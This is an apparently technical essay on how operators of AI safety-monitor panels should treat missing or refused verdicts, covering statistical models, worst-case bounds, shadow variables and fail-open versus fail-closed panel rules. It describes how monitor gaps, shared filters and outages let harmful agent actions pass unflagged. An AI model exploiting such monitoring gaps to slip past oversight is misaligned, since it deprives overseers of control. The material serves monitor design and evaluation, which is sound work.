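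Skipping real gaps also distorts the error rates. A monitor in the example flags 55% of the harmful items it answers and 5.5% of the harmless ones it answers. An operator who used these rates and ignored the two gaps would put the probability of harm at 20%. Using all the evidence gives 56%, and using the monitors' full error rates gives 8%.

If the log records why each verdict is missing, the table can have a separate column for each cause. Suppose timeouts account for 4 percentage points of the missing rate on both harmful and harmless items. A timeout then has a ratio of 1, and the other missing verdicts have a ratio of 5.9 instead of 3.8. But each column adds two rates to estimate per monitor, and rare causes may have too few cases to estimate them well.

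### What the log can teach without true labels

Even when nobody knows which items are harmful, we can estimate how often a monitor gives no verdict on harmful items by looking at how its gaps coincide with another monitor's flags. In the example, monitor A gives no verdict on 12% of all items, 21% of those that monitor B flags, and 10% of those that B passes. If A's gaps were unrelated to harm and the two monitors were otherwise independent, all three figures would be the same.

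Two monitors are not enough, however, because the extended model then has nine unknowns and the log supplies only eight independent frequencies. With three monitors, there are 13 unknowns and 26 independent frequencies, and the log generally determines the tables as long as each monitor behaves differently on harmful and harmless items.

Even then, an analyst can't tell from the log which of the two groups is harmful, because swapping the labels "harmful" and "harmless" throughout the model leaves its fit unchanged. Analysts usually settle this by assuming that most monitors flag harmful items more often than harmless ones. EM can also stop at a solution that is not the best one, so it is sensible to run it from several starting points.

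Other methods estimate the tables by comparing pairs of reviewers. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues' *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) proves that this can work even if each reviewer labels only some of the items, provided that reviewers share enough items and some of them are good at recognising each class. Ibrahim and Fu's *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) covers the case where two reviewers have no items in common, and reconstructs the missing comparison from other pairs. One of its methods has designated reviewers label items that the two had already labelled.

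Both methods compare two annotators on the items that both labelled. If the blanks come from refusals, those items are not a fair sample. In the five-monitor example, only 5% of the items that two given monitors both answer are harmful, half the true share. Recording "missing" as an answer avoids this problem because every monitor the operator asked then has an outcome for every item.

The two groups EM finds may not be harmful and harmless items. EM fits the split that best explains why outcomes occur together. If medical questions lead to both refusals and mistaken flags, the best split may be between medical and other items. The "probability of harm" would then be the probability that an item is about medicine.

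### Abstention in weak supervision

Researchers in weak supervision, which trains models on cheap, noisy labels, have dealt with abstaining reviewers for a decade. *Data Programming* (2016) introduced labelling functions, short programs that each label some of the data and may contradict one another. One function might flag any message that contains a password and abstain on all others. A statistical model then estimates how reliable each function is and combines their labels. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) built this method into a system that needs no true labels. On six datasets, models trained on its labels came within an average of 3.6% of the performance of models trained on large hand-labelled sets.

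These models record abstentions but don't necessarily treat them as evidence. *Interactive Weak Supervision* (2020) describes a typical model with two weights for each function, one for its accuracy and one for how often it gives a label. The second weight is the same for both classes, so it cancels when the model compares them. An abstention therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, even if the function in practice abstains much more often on one class than the other.

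*Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision* (2018) treats abstention as one of a function's possible outputs and lets accuracy differ between classes. This matters most for functions that can give only one label and otherwise abstain, which the paper found to be the most common kind. Suppose a keyword rule flags 40% of harmful items and 2% of harmless ones, and never returns a pass. It abstains on 60% of harmful items and 98% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.61, so an abstention is mild evidence that an item is harmless. In the paper's experiments, modelling the classes separately raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over earlier approaches, though some of that gain may have come from better use of the labels rather than the abstentions.

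Software can leave the choice to the user. flippers, a weak-supervision library, has a setting called "ignore_abstains", which is off by default.

Abstention can also help when a model gives it no weight. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) compared labelling functions that could abstain on uncertain cases with functions that had to answer. Allowing abstention improved the labels on every dataset, and every item still got a label from some function. The paper attributes the improvement to fewer wrong votes, which is a different benefit from treating abstention as evidence.

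### When several judges go silent together

Multiplying the ratios counts each gap as a separate piece of evidence. If the two missing monitors in the example run behind the same provider's filter and always go missing together, their gaps are only one piece of evidence. The correct multiplier is then 3.8 instead of 14.8, and the probability of harm is 25%, not 56%.

The error grows with the number of monitors. If all five monitors return nothing, the formula for independent monitors gives a 99% probability of harm, but if one filter blocked all five, the probability is only 30%. A rare technical fault can cause a similar error. Suppose the monitors are otherwise independent, but an outage silences the whole panel on 1% of items, whatever their content. When all five verdicts are missing, the outage is usually the cause, and the probability of harm is 15%.

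The simplest repair is to treat a block by one provider as a single outcome and estimate one ratio for it. But judges also share errors in the verdicts they do return. Acharya and colleagues describe correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between AI judges as typical. When judges share errors, Dawid and Skene's method can do worse than a majority vote, because it may rate a group of judges with the same bias as accurate. In *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), the method was about 15 percentage points less accurate than a majority vote on two sets of preference judgments, but more accurate on several other datasets.

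Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, tackle shared errors with a model from the physics of magnets. Each judge has a tendency to vote 1, and each pair of judges has a coupling that makes matching 1s more or less likely. For votes $J_1,\dots,J_k$ of 0 or 1, the model is

$$P(J\mid T=t)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_jh_j^{(t)}J_j+\sum_{j<k}W_{jk}^{(t)}J_jJ_k\Big)$$

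The tendencies *h* and couplings *W* may differ between the two true states. In one of the paper's constructed examples with three judges, a method that assumes independence gives one label a 97% probability when the correct probability is 4%, even though it has the right error rates for each judge.

The researchers also tested ten real judges, fitting every model without true labels. Their most flexible model was 91% accurate at judging whether a passage answered a question, compared with 82% for a weighted vote that assumed independence. The figures were 79% and 69% for toxic comments, and 80% and 74% for summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the most strongly coupled pair on all three tasks. But judges from the same provider weren't always strongly coupled. On summaries, the two DeepSeek models had a slightly weaker coupling than the average pair from different companies.

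This model can't represent a missing verdict, because every vote must be 0 or 1. The paper mentions refusal behaviour as one reason judges' errors might be linked more closely in one class than in the other, but a refusal can't appear in the data. It also notes that the related Potts model can handle more than two options. "Missing" could be one of them, and a provider's filter would then show up as a strong coupling between the missing verdicts of that provider's judges.

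Such a model could use evidence that is lost when each monitor's ratio is calculated separately. Suppose each of five monitors fails to return a verdict on 10% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones. A single missing verdict then has a ratio of 1, so it isn't evidence either way. But if a filter blocks all five monitors at once on harmful items, while the gaps on harmless items are independent, all five verdicts will be missing on 10% of harmful items and only 0.001% of harmless ones, a ratio of 10,000.

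*CARE* takes another approach to shared errors. It assumes that scores reflect both an item's true quality and hidden factors that sway many judges at once, such as a preference for long answers, and it uses the correlations between judges to separate the two. Zhao and colleagues report errors up to 26.8% lower than those of existing methods. The 26.8% reduction is relative to a majority vote, and on the same dataset the reduction relative to a plain average was about 9%.

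The model works from a table of scores and, again, doesn't account for missing ones. For each dataset, the researchers excluded any judge with more than 10% missing or out-of-range outputs. That may be sensible for a judge that can't follow the format, but each monitor in the five-monitor example gives no verdict on 12.2% of items, so this rule would remove the entire panel. Filling the gaps with a fixed number such as zero could be worse. *CARE* normally treats the strongest factor the judges share as quality, and if several judges refused the same items, that factor might be refusal instead.

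### Why the ratio needs labelled items

An operator can't tell from the log alone whether a model has separated harmful from harmless items or merely medical from non-medical ones. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest using small labelled validation sets to check how well the probabilities match reality and to help decide how complicated a model to use. For a missing verdict, a fairly small audit can measure the likelihood ratio directly, because the ratio also equals

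$$\frac{\text{odds of harm among the monitor's gaps}}{\text{odds of harm among all items}}$$

In the example, people who labelled a random sample of the items missing one monitor's verdict would find about 30% harmful, compared with 10% of all items. The odds are 0.43 and 0.11, again a ratio of 3.8. The operator can also include the audited items in the EM algorithm with their true states fixed, which identifies the harmful group.

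A small audit gives only a rough estimate of the ratio between the two missing-verdict rates. If people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless items, and the monitor gives no verdict on the expected 36.5% of the harmful items and 9.5% of the harmless ones, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 2.0 to 7.4. If both missing monitors have the same ratio, the probability of harm for the item with one flag, two passes and two missing verdicts ranges from 25% to 83% across that interval. With 1,000 items of each kind, the range narrows to 46% to 66%. An operator who uses this probability to choose an action should check whether the whole range supports the same choice.

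The software also has to recognise a gap, which may take another model when the monitor declines in ordinary prose. *AbstentionBench* tested three AI judges on the similar task of detecting abstentions in models' answers, and all three were 88% or 89% accurate. The judge it chose missed 17% of the abstentions. If a log recorded that share of a monitor's gaps as passes, the ratio for a pass in the example would rise from 0.33 to 0.40, and real passes would look less reassuring than they are.

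Even a well-measured ratio can become outdated when a provider updates a model or its filter. Suppose a new version of the monitors no longer refuses anything, so verdicts are missing only because of timeouts. An operator who still used the old ratio would give the item a 56% probability of harm instead of the correct 8%. The old ratio could be just as misleading if a new version became more cautious about everything. If its verdicts were missing on 40% of harmful items and 30% of harmless ones, the ratio would fall to 1.3 and the probability to 13%, even though many more verdicts would be missing than before.

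A stable overall rate of gaps doesn't prove that the ratio is stable. A monitor that returned no verdict on 12.2% of harmful items and 12.2% of harmless ones would have the same overall rate as the monitors in the example, but its gaps would not be evidence of harm. The operator can detect such a change by recording the model version with every verdict and rerunning a fixed set of labelled items after each update, provided the set still resembles real traffic. Between audits, the operator can track how often a monitor returns no verdict on items that another monitor flags. If that rate fell from 21% to 12% while the overall rate stayed the same, the gaps would probably have stopped indicating harm. The second monitor should come from a different provider, since one update could otherwise change both.

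## What can be concluded without knowing why verdicts are missing

To correct for missing verdicts, an operator needs an assumption or extra data, such as an assumed distribution, a value of δ (how much more often the missing verdicts would have been flags than the returned ones) or a set of labelled items. Without any of these, the log still limits how high or low the true rate can be, but it can't rule out that the missing verdicts bias the estimate.

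### Two explanations for one log

In the thousand-item example, the reviewer returned 20 flags and 60 passes on the 200 sensitive items and left 120 gaps. At least two different situations would produce exactly that log:

| | Harmful items | Answered if harmful | Answered if harmless | Flags, passes, gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing not at random (MNAR) | 100 | 20% | 60% | 20, 60, 120 |
| Missing at random (MAR) | 50 | 40% | 40% | 20, 60, 120 |

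A longer log wouldn't help, because both rows would grow in the same proportions.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, argue that this is always possible. They take any fitted MNAR model, keep everything it implies about the observed data, and replace only its description of the missing values. The fit stays the same because no observed value depends on the part they replace. When the topic is always recorded but the verdict sometimes isn't, as in this table, they divide each topic's missing verdicts in the same proportions as its returned ones. That makes 120 × 20/80 = 30 of the missing verdicts harmful, as in the MAR row.

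Their recipe for more complicated data needs a correction. It fills the gaps using the MNAR model's distribution for all items together. In the example, half of all sensitive items are harmful under that model, so the recipe would fill 60 of the 120 gaps as harmful. The reviewer would then have answered 20 of 80 harmful items and 60 of 120 harmless ones, which is still MNAR. Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa (2026), in *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random*, explain that the recipe gives a MAR model only under an extra condition, which Kano identified in 2014. But they also cite a 1997 result by Robins and Gill showing that, for verdicts with a fixed set of labels, some MAR model always reproduces the observed data. That model may imply a different share of harmful items, as it does in the table.

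No test on the returned verdicts alone can show that the others are missing at random (MAR). A good fit for a missing-not-at-random (MNAR) model isn't evidence against MAR unless the operator already has reason to believe that model. Diggle and Kenward's test for informative dropout gave apparent evidence against MAR only by assuming that their model was right, which is why two unusual cows in the data could reverse the result.

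An operator can still use the log to refute stronger claims. The reviewer left 60% of sensitive items unanswered and 5% of ordinary ones, so the verdicts are not missing completely at random (MCAR). *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) shows that some more detailed assumptions can also be tested. Suppose an operator with two monitors assumes that A's verdicts are missing purely by chance, and that whether B's verdict is missing depends only on whether A answered and what A's verdict was. That model has seven parameters, while the log has eight independent frequencies, so some logs would contradict it. Even if a log fits the model, the model could be wrong, because models in which verdicts are missing not at random (MNAR) could fit the same log.

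### Filling every gap both ways

The overall flag rate is a weighted average of the rates among answered and missing verdicts:

$$E[Y]=P(R=1)\,E[Y\mid R=1]+P(R=0)\,E[Y\mid R=0]$$

The operator can compute everything here except the last average, which must lie between 0 and 1. Putting in those two values gives the worst-case bounds that the economist Charles Manski developed from the late 1980s onwards:

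$$P(R=1)\,E[Y\mid R=1]\;\le\;E[Y]\;\le\;P(R=1)\,E[Y\mid R=1]+P(R=0)$$

The full thousand-item log contains 58 flags and 160 missing verdicts. If none of the missing verdicts would have been a flag, the flag rate is 5.8%, and if all of them would have been, it is 21.8%. The MAR estimate of 9% and the true rate of 14% both lie between these bounds. An operator who must act if the rate reaches 10% can't decide from the bounds alone. If the threshold is 25%, the operator can conclude that the rate is below it without knowing why the reviewer skipped items.

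The interval's width equals the share of verdicts that are missing, here 16 points. For scores from 1 to *M*, the width is *M* − 1 times that share, so the same 16% would leave the average on a ten-point severity scale uncertain by 1.44 points. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, derive these bounds and show that they are sharp, meaning that every value inside them is compatible with the observed data, so a better analysis of the same verdicts cannot narrow them.

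If the 1,000 items are a sample from a much larger stream, sampling error widens the interval further, to roughly 4.4% to 24.4% with 95% margins. More items would shrink those margins but not the 16 points between the original bounds.

The same method works for a single item. If one of five monitors flags an item, two pass it and two give no verdict, the complete panel would have cast between one and three flags. Three would be a majority, so the panel's decision is undetermined. If one monitor flags the item, three pass it and one gives no verdict, there could be at most two flags, so the item passes whatever the missing verdict would have been.

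### A plebiscite, a judge and TikTok

Molenberghs and colleagues tried their method on a survey for which the answer later became known. A month before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia, the survey asked 2,074 people whether they would attend and whether they favoured independence. Many said "don't know" to one question or both. Because the authorities would treat staying at home as a "no", the figure of interest was the share who would attend and vote "yes":

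| Method | Estimated "yes" share |
|---|---|
| Complete answers only | 92.8% |
| MAR, using both questions | 89.2% |
| An MNAR model | 78.2% |
| Worst-case bounds | 69.4% to 90.4% |
| Plebiscite result | 88.5% |

MAR did well here, and Molenberghs and colleagues see this as support for making it the main analysis. But this is only one survey, and nobody could have checked the estimate before the vote. The table contains a stronger argument against dropping incomplete answers. Doing so gives 92.8%, which is outside the worst-case bounds, so no possible set of answers from the undecided could have produced it. Dropping incomplete answers removed people who planned to stay at home but had no opinion on independence, even though they were definite "no"s.

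*JudgeSense* used worst-case bounds for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge that refused about a quarter of its calls on medical passages. The score is the share of 500 prompt pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict under two wordings, and 130 pairs were undetermined. Sonnet's score is 0.486 if it would have contradicted itself on all 130 and 0.746 if it would have been consistent on all of them. The researchers prefer this wide interval to a single figure that rests on an untestable assumption.

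Sonnet scores below 0.8 even at the top of the interval, and *JudgeSense* interprets a score that low as a sign that rewording changes more than one verdict in five. Part of the shortfall comes from unreadable output, which counts as disagreement. Sonnet also scores lower than Claude Opus 4.7, whatever the missing verdicts would have been. Opus scored 0.964 on the pairs it answered and refused about 5% of calls, so at most about 51 of its pairs are missing. Even if it had contradicted itself on all of them, it would have scored about 0.87.

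Saffari and Pierri's bounds for their TikTok study are much narrower. They counted every blocked or unreadable video first as harmful and then as harmless, and the headline rates moved by at most 1 to 3 percentage points. Italy still had the highest rate. The bounds are narrower because little more than 1% of the videos lacked a verdict, compared with 26% of Sonnet's pairs. Gaps clustered on particular content in both studies, but that doesn't affect the width of the bounds.

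The filter does affect rates for individual categories. It blocked about 4.8% of the videos from searches related to nudity, so the bounds for that group are at least 4.8 points wide. Worst-case bounds account for missing verdicts but not mistaken ones. Before Saffari and Pierri adjusted for the judge's measured error rates, Italy's estimate was higher than France's at every age. After the adjustment, the estimate for the 40-year-old persona in France rose to about 49%, above Italy's 38%.

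### Assuming only a direction

An operator may be willing to assume that missing items are harmful at least as often as answered items on the same topic, without knowing how much more often. Under this monotonicity assumption, at least 25% of the 120 missing sensitive items and 5% of the 40 missing ordinary items in the thousand-item log are harmful, or at least 32 in all. The lower bound rises from 5.8% to 9%, which is the MAR estimate, and the upper bound stays at 21.8%.

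If the operator also has good reason to treat the ordinary gaps as MAR, perhaps because they were all logged as timeouts, only two of those 40 are harmful and the upper bound falls to 18%. The interval, now 9% to 18%, still includes the 10% threshold.

The assumed direction can be wrong. For a reviewer who speaks up only to object, the MAR estimate would be an upper bound instead.

Conditions that change how often the reviewer answers can also help. In the server-load example, the reviewer received 200 sensitive items in quiet hours and 200 in busy ones. The quiet hours produced 40 flags and 80 missing verdicts, so between 20% and 60% of those items were harmful. The busy hours produced 10 flags and 150 missing verdicts, so the range was 5% to 80%. If the operator assigned items to hours at random, the harmful share should be the same in both, apart from chance, so it must lie where the ranges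 overlap, between 20% and 60%.

The selection model gave exactly 50% from the same data, but only 33% when random timeouts violated its assumption about the reviewer's reluctance. In that case the overlap would still be 20% to 60%, which contains the true 50%. If the operator can't assign items at random but believes that harmful ones are at least as common in busy hours as at other times, the busy-hour lower bound still rises from 5% to 20%.

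### Reviewing a random sample of the gaps

Labelling some of the missing items is usually the most effective way to narrow the bounds. Suppose people review a random 30 of the 120 sensitive gaps and find 20 harmful, as in the earlier example. The best estimate is then that 80 of the 120 are harmful. If the ordinary gaps are MAR, the estimated overall rate is 14%, plus or minus about 1.8 points at 95% confidence. The interval was 16 points wide before the review, and now runs from about 12% to 16%, entirely above the threshold for action.

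The number of labels needed hardly depends on the size of the log. With a million items in the same proportions, 30 labels would still be enough to estimate the rate to within about two points, if people chose which gaps to label at random from all the sensitive ones. They would need to label about 70 of the 120 gaps in the original log to halve the margin.

The operator should also label a few of the 40 ordinary gaps. If the operator makes no assumption about them, they could raise the estimate by as much as 3.8 points.

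The sample has to be random, because retrying every refused call and keeping the ones that succeed selects the items the reviewer was least reluctant to judge. People who label the sample may also skip the worst items, leaving some verdicts still missing. Each of the 30 sampled items represents four missing verdicts, or 0.4 points of the overall rate, so three unlabelled items would widen the interval by 1.2 points.

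Human labels show how many of the refused items are harmful (*T*), not how many the monitor would have flagged (*Y*). An operator who wants the monitor's flag rate needs the monitor itself to judge the sampled items.

Prediction-powered inference uses an AI model to supplement human labels, which can make estimates more precise. The model predicts a label for every item, and the analyst corrects the average prediction using the model's average error on the items that people labelled. The method works even if the model is biased, but Chen and colleagues point out that the labelled items must be a random subset. They wanted a method for cases where random labelling isn't possible.

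### Shadow variables

Their method uses a shadow variable, which is related to the missing verdict but, once that verdict is fixed, has no further connection with whether the reviewer answered. It is the mirror image of the exclusion variable in a selection model, which affects answering but not the verdict. In symbols, a shadow variable *F* satisfies

$$F\perp R\mid Y,X$$

Suppose a second AI model predicts whether each of the 200 sensitive items is harmful, including those the reviewer skipped:

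| | Predicted harmful | Predicted harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flagged | 16 | 4 |
| Reviewer passed | 12 | 48 |
| No verdict | 72 | 48 |

Among answered items, the model predicts "harmful" for 80% of those the reviewer flagged and 20% of those it passed. If *F* is a shadow variable, the same percentages apply to the gaps. Let *h* be the number of harmful items among the 120 gaps. Then

$$0.8h+0.2(120-h)=72$$

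and *h* = 80, the correct number. The second model is wrong about one item in five, yet the calculation recovers the truth, because the answered items reveal how often it makes each kind of mistake.

Treating the prediction as just another recorded feature would give a much lower estimate. Among the answered items, 57% of those the model predicted to be harmful were harmful, compared with 8% of the others. Under MAR, the same rates apply to the missing items, so only about 45 of them would be harmful and the overall rate would be 10.5% instead of 14%. Both calculations use the same table, but MAR assumes that items with the same prediction are equally likely to be harmful whether they were answered or missing, whereas the shadow condition assumes that the model's error rates on harmful and harmless items are the same in both groups.

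Chen and colleagues write the calculation in terms of *w(y)*, the odds that the reviewer stays silent when the verdict would be *y*. For each possible prediction *f*,

$$\sum_y \alpha(f,y)\,w(y)=\beta(f)$$

α(*f*, *y*) is the share of items with prediction *f* and a returned verdict *y*, and β(*f*) is the share with prediction *f* and no verdict. The example gives two equations with two unknowns. Solving them gives odds of a missing verdict of 4 for harmful items and 2/3 for harmless ones. The ratio of these odds, 6, is the κ that had to be assumed in the selection model.

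With a five-point score there are five unknowns, but a yes-or-no prediction supplies only two equations. Older shadow-variable methods exclude such cases by requiring "completeness", which roughly means that the predictions vary enough to separate all the possible scores. Chen and colleagues drop that requirement and call the result a *weak* shadow variable. Many sets of odds may then satisfy the equations, and two linear programs find the lowest and highest averages among them. The interval between these averages is never wider than the worst-case bounds, and it is just as wide if the predictions are pure noise.

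The researchers tested the method on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for satisfaction. All the ratings were known, so they hid some. They asked AI models to play customers with assigned personalities and state how likely each would be to leave a rating. They also asked AI models to assess the conversations from the viewpoint of that particular customer, a typical customer or a neutral service auditor. These assessments served as the shadow variables.

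The intervals averaged 0.23 points wide, against 2.05 for the worst-case bounds. A width of 2.05 on a five-point scale means about half the ratings were missing. The intervals were narrow even though the assessments' average rank correlation with the real ratings was only 0.29 to 0.39. The intervals' midpoints were off by 0.06 points on average, less than the estimates from any single-number method in the comparison, including a Heckman model.

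Midpoints aren't always so accurate. In a separate simulation with ratings from 1 to 6, the method's interval was 3.893 to 4.132 and the true average was 3.900, close to the lower end. The main test also used simulated customers, and real people may decide whether to leave a rating for reasons that an AI assessment of the conversation also picks up, which would violate the shadow condition.

The researchers therefore let the condition fail by a chosen amount. Among items that would have received the same verdict, they allow the odds of a missing verdict to vary with the prediction, up to some factor above or below the average. In the example, a factor of 1.5 widens the single estimate of 80 harmful gaps to a range of about 64 to 99, and the overall rate to a range of 12.4% to 15.9%. At a factor of 3, the prediction no longer narrows the range, and the number of harmful gaps could again be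 anywhere from 0 to 120.

### Can a model like the missing judge fill in for it?

A shadow variable needs a value for every item, including those the judge didn't answer. The obvious source is predictions from a similar model, perhaps a smaller one from the same provider, but that model may not answer those items either. If the two models share a filter, it would remove the predictions for the same items that lack verdicts. This isn't inevitable, since Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all the medical prompts that Sonnet refused. Even so, having a prediction for every item meets only the easier requirement for a shadow variable.

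The harder condition is that, among items with the same verdict, the features that make the judge refuse must not also affect the similar model's prediction. Suppose some harmful items use openly violent wording and others are less obviously harmful. The judge refuses the violent ones more often, and the similar model recognises them more easily. Among the items with missing verdicts, the similar model might then predict "harmful" for 95% of the harmful items and 30% of the harmless ones, instead of 80% and 20%. It would mark 88 of the 120 missing verdicts as harmful. An operator who still used the old percentages would conclude that 107 were harmful, when the true number is 80, and would put the overall rate at 16.7%.

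Related models are likely to share such reactions. *JudgeSense* treats judges from one vendor as a cluster because they share training data and methods, and Kohli found correlated errors even across families. Shared reactions are a risk when a model resembles the judge without matching it. A model that perfectly reproduced the verdicts the judge would have given would satisfy the condition automatically, because it would add no information beyond those verdicts.

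Chen and colleagues found a version of this trade-off. Assessments written from the individual customer's viewpoint could predict the rating better, but they were also more likely to pick up traits that affected whether the customer responded. Auditor prompts gave narrower intervals on average (0.222 points, against 0.255), and yes-or-no questions gave the narrowest, at 0.162. They recommend impersonal, factual questions, such as whether the conversation resolved the customer's problem.

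For a panel, that suggests asking a model from another provider whether an agent deleted files outside its working folder, rather than whether monitor A would have flagged the action. The operator can also record features that may trigger refusals, such as violent wording, and apply the method separately to items with and without them. If wording is the only thing that affects both models, this removes the problem in the example.

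The shadow condition can't be tested directly from the log, but some logs are inconsistent with it. The second model predicts "harmful" for 80% of flagged items and 20% of passed ones. If the condition holds, the model's rate of "harmful" predictions among items with missing verdicts must lie between those figures, apart from random error. A rate of 90% would show that the condition had failed. The condition fails in the violent-wording example, but the rate there is 73%, which is within the range, so this check doesn't detect the failure.

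A follow-up sample offers a better check. If the condition holds and people find 20 harmful items among the items with missing verdicts they review, the second model should have predicted "harmful" for about 16. In the violent-wording example, the count would typically be 19. But a count of 19 or 20 would occur about 7% of the time even if the condition held, so a sample this small can reliably detect only larger failures of the condition.

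## Rules for a live panel when reviewers are missing

A panel that guards a running agent often has only seconds to decide on an action, so its software needs a rule for missing verdicts before the first one occurs. An operator estimating last month's flag rate has time to have people label a sample of the missing verdicts. Engineers call a system fail-open if it lets an item go ahead when a check fails, and fail-closed if it stops the item. A panel's check usually fails only partly, because some of its monitors have answered.

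### One item under seven rules

Take the earlier item on which one monitor returned a flag, two returned passes and two returned nothing:

| Rule | What the panel does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of respondents | Drops the gaps | Goes ahead, two to one |
| Fixed denominator | Stops an item only if three of the five monitors flag it | Goes ahead, with one flag |
| Gaps count as flags | Adds the gaps to the flags | Stops, three to two |
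| Quorum | Decides only if enough monitors answered | Goes ahead with a quorum of three; no decision with a quorum of four |
| Retry | Asks the two silent monitors again | Stops only if both now flag it |
| Substitute | Asks two monitors from another provider | Stops only if both flag it |
| Escalation | Sends the item to a person | Waits for that person |

With a fixed denominator, the result depends on whether the rule requires a number of flags or a number of passes. "Three flags to stop" counts every missing verdict as a pass, while "three passes to go ahead" counts each one as a flag and would stop this item. An operator who writes "three out of five" into the software has therefore chosen between failing open and failing closed, perhaps without noticing.

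The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* accepts a claim if at least two of its three judges do. If one judge is missing and the software still requires two votes, the other two must both accept. That makes the grading stricter for reasons unrelated to the answer. The effect could be large, because each pair of judges often disagreed.

A quorum only determines whether the panel may decide. The operator still needs a rule for the items that fall short.

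### Detection and false alarms

In the five-monitor example, monitors lose half of their flags but few of their passes. If the panel treats gaps as flags, each monitor counts against a harmful item 71.5% of the time (35% returned flags plus 36.5% gaps) and against a harmless one 14.5% of the time. The panel stops an item when at least three of the five monitors count against it.

The last column below is for an outage that removes 40% of all verdicts at random, with no other gaps:

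| Rule | Harmful items stopped | Harmless items stopped | Harmless items stopped in the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of respondents | 46.5% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Fixed denominator (three flags to stop) | 23.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Gaps count as flags | 85.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% |

On a normal day, counting gaps as flags catches slightly more harmful items than the complete panel would (83.7%), but also raises more false alarms (2.4% against 0.9%). During the outage, it wrongly stops about 43% of harmless items, or 48% if the monitors also keep refusing as usual, and few services could keep running with that many false alarms.

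Whether it is worth counting missing verdicts as flags on a normal day depends on how common harm is. Among 1,000 items of which 100 are harmful, switching to this rule from a majority vote of those who responded catches 39 more harmful items and stops 20 more harmless ones. If only one item in 1,000 is harmful, catching 39 more harmful items means stopping about 2,240 more harmless ones. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis puts the toxic share of ToxicChat, a test set of real prompts to a public chatbot, at roughly 7%. Harmful actions by a company's own agents may be much rarer.

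Deployed monitors give some idea of how many false alarms operators accept. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which Anthropic's Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the check flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Compared with a rate like 1%, an extra 1.5 percentage points of false alarms is large, but operators might conceivably accept a rule that adds that many.

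### When to send an item to a person

If the panel has a quorum of four and sends every item with fewer than four verdicts to a person, that person receives 60% of the harmful items and 7.4% of the harmless ones in the example. The panel stops some of the other harmful items itself, so 78% of harmful items are either stopped or reviewed.

It is better to send an item to a person only when the missing verdicts could change the decision, which means that neither flags nor passes have reached three. This rule sends 62% of harmful items and 2.3% of harmless ones for review, and 86% of harmful items are either stopped or reviewed. If a tenth of items are harmful, the reviewer sees 8.3% of all items, compared with 12.7% under the quorum. The quorum sends items with three passes and two gaps for review, although the missing votes can't change the result, and it lets through items with two flags,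 two passes and one gap, where the missing vote decides.

Neither version works well during the outage. Even the better test would then send about 44% of all items to human review, more than five times the usual load, and a reviewer with a queue that long would also leave some items without a verdict. Automated steps before human review, like those in OpenAI's monitoring system, can handle some of these items. A priority score, like the one in Claude's self-assessment, would at least let reviewers take the most urgent cases first.

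### Retries and substitutes

Retrying works well for brief, random faults. If each attempt independently fails 40% of the time, one retry leaves 16% of verdicts missing and a second leaves 6.4%. Under the rule that counts missing verdicts as flags, the share of harmless items stopped falls from 43% to 10% with one retry and to 3% with two. Retrying helps less in real outages, because the fault that stopped the first call often stops the next one too, and the retries add traffic to a service that may already be overloaded. When a retry succeeds, the operator should also keep the first outcome in the log, because a monitor's initial refusal may be evidence that the item is harmful.

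A substitute from another provider helps when a filter blocks the same item every time. If a substitute with the same error rates answers whenever a verdict is missing, the panel catches 69% of harmful items with 0.2% false alarms. This is much better than 46.5% but below the complete panel's 83.7%, because the substitute gives its own verdict rather than the lost one. About 96% of the verdicts lost on harmful items were flags, while the substitute flags only 70% of harmful items.

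Substitutes also take time. In the example, at least one monitor gives no verdict on 44% of items, so calling a substitute only after a verdict is missing would delay nearly half the traffic. Traefik's *From Regex to GPU* (2026), a post from a company that sells software for routing network traffic, warns that three checks in series can add several seconds to a request. tianpan.co's *your guardrail is a model too* (2026) notes that checks run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one. An operator could therefore call the substitute at the same time as the panel, but this would add an extra call for every item.

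The same post recommends giving each check a time budget. If a product must show its first word within two seconds and the check takes 400 milliseconds in the slowest 1% of cases, the model has 1.6 seconds left. But time limits also cause missing verdicts. If each of five monitors has a limit that 99% of its calls meet, about 4.9% of items will lose at least one verdict, and these may well be the long or difficult items.

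### The cost of being wrong

None of these rules takes account of how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *q* be the probability that an item is harmful, given everything the panel returned and failed to return. Let $C_{\text{miss}}$ be the cost of letting a harmful item through and $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of stopping a harmless one. Letting the item through has an expected cost of $q\,C_{\text{miss}}$, and stopping it has an expected cost of $(1-q)\,C_{\text{false}}$. Stopping is cheaper when

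$$q\,C_{\text{miss}}>(1-q)\,C_{\text{false}},\qquad\text{or}\qquad q>\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, 16.7% if a miss is five times as bad, and 4.8% if a miss is 20 times as bad.

The item with one flag, two passes and two gaps has a 56% probability of harm if the operator counts the gaps as evidence and 8% if the operator ignores them. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator stops the item either way. The decision depends on how the operator treats the gaps when a miss is between about 0.8 and 11.6 times as bad, which probably covers many ordinary cases.

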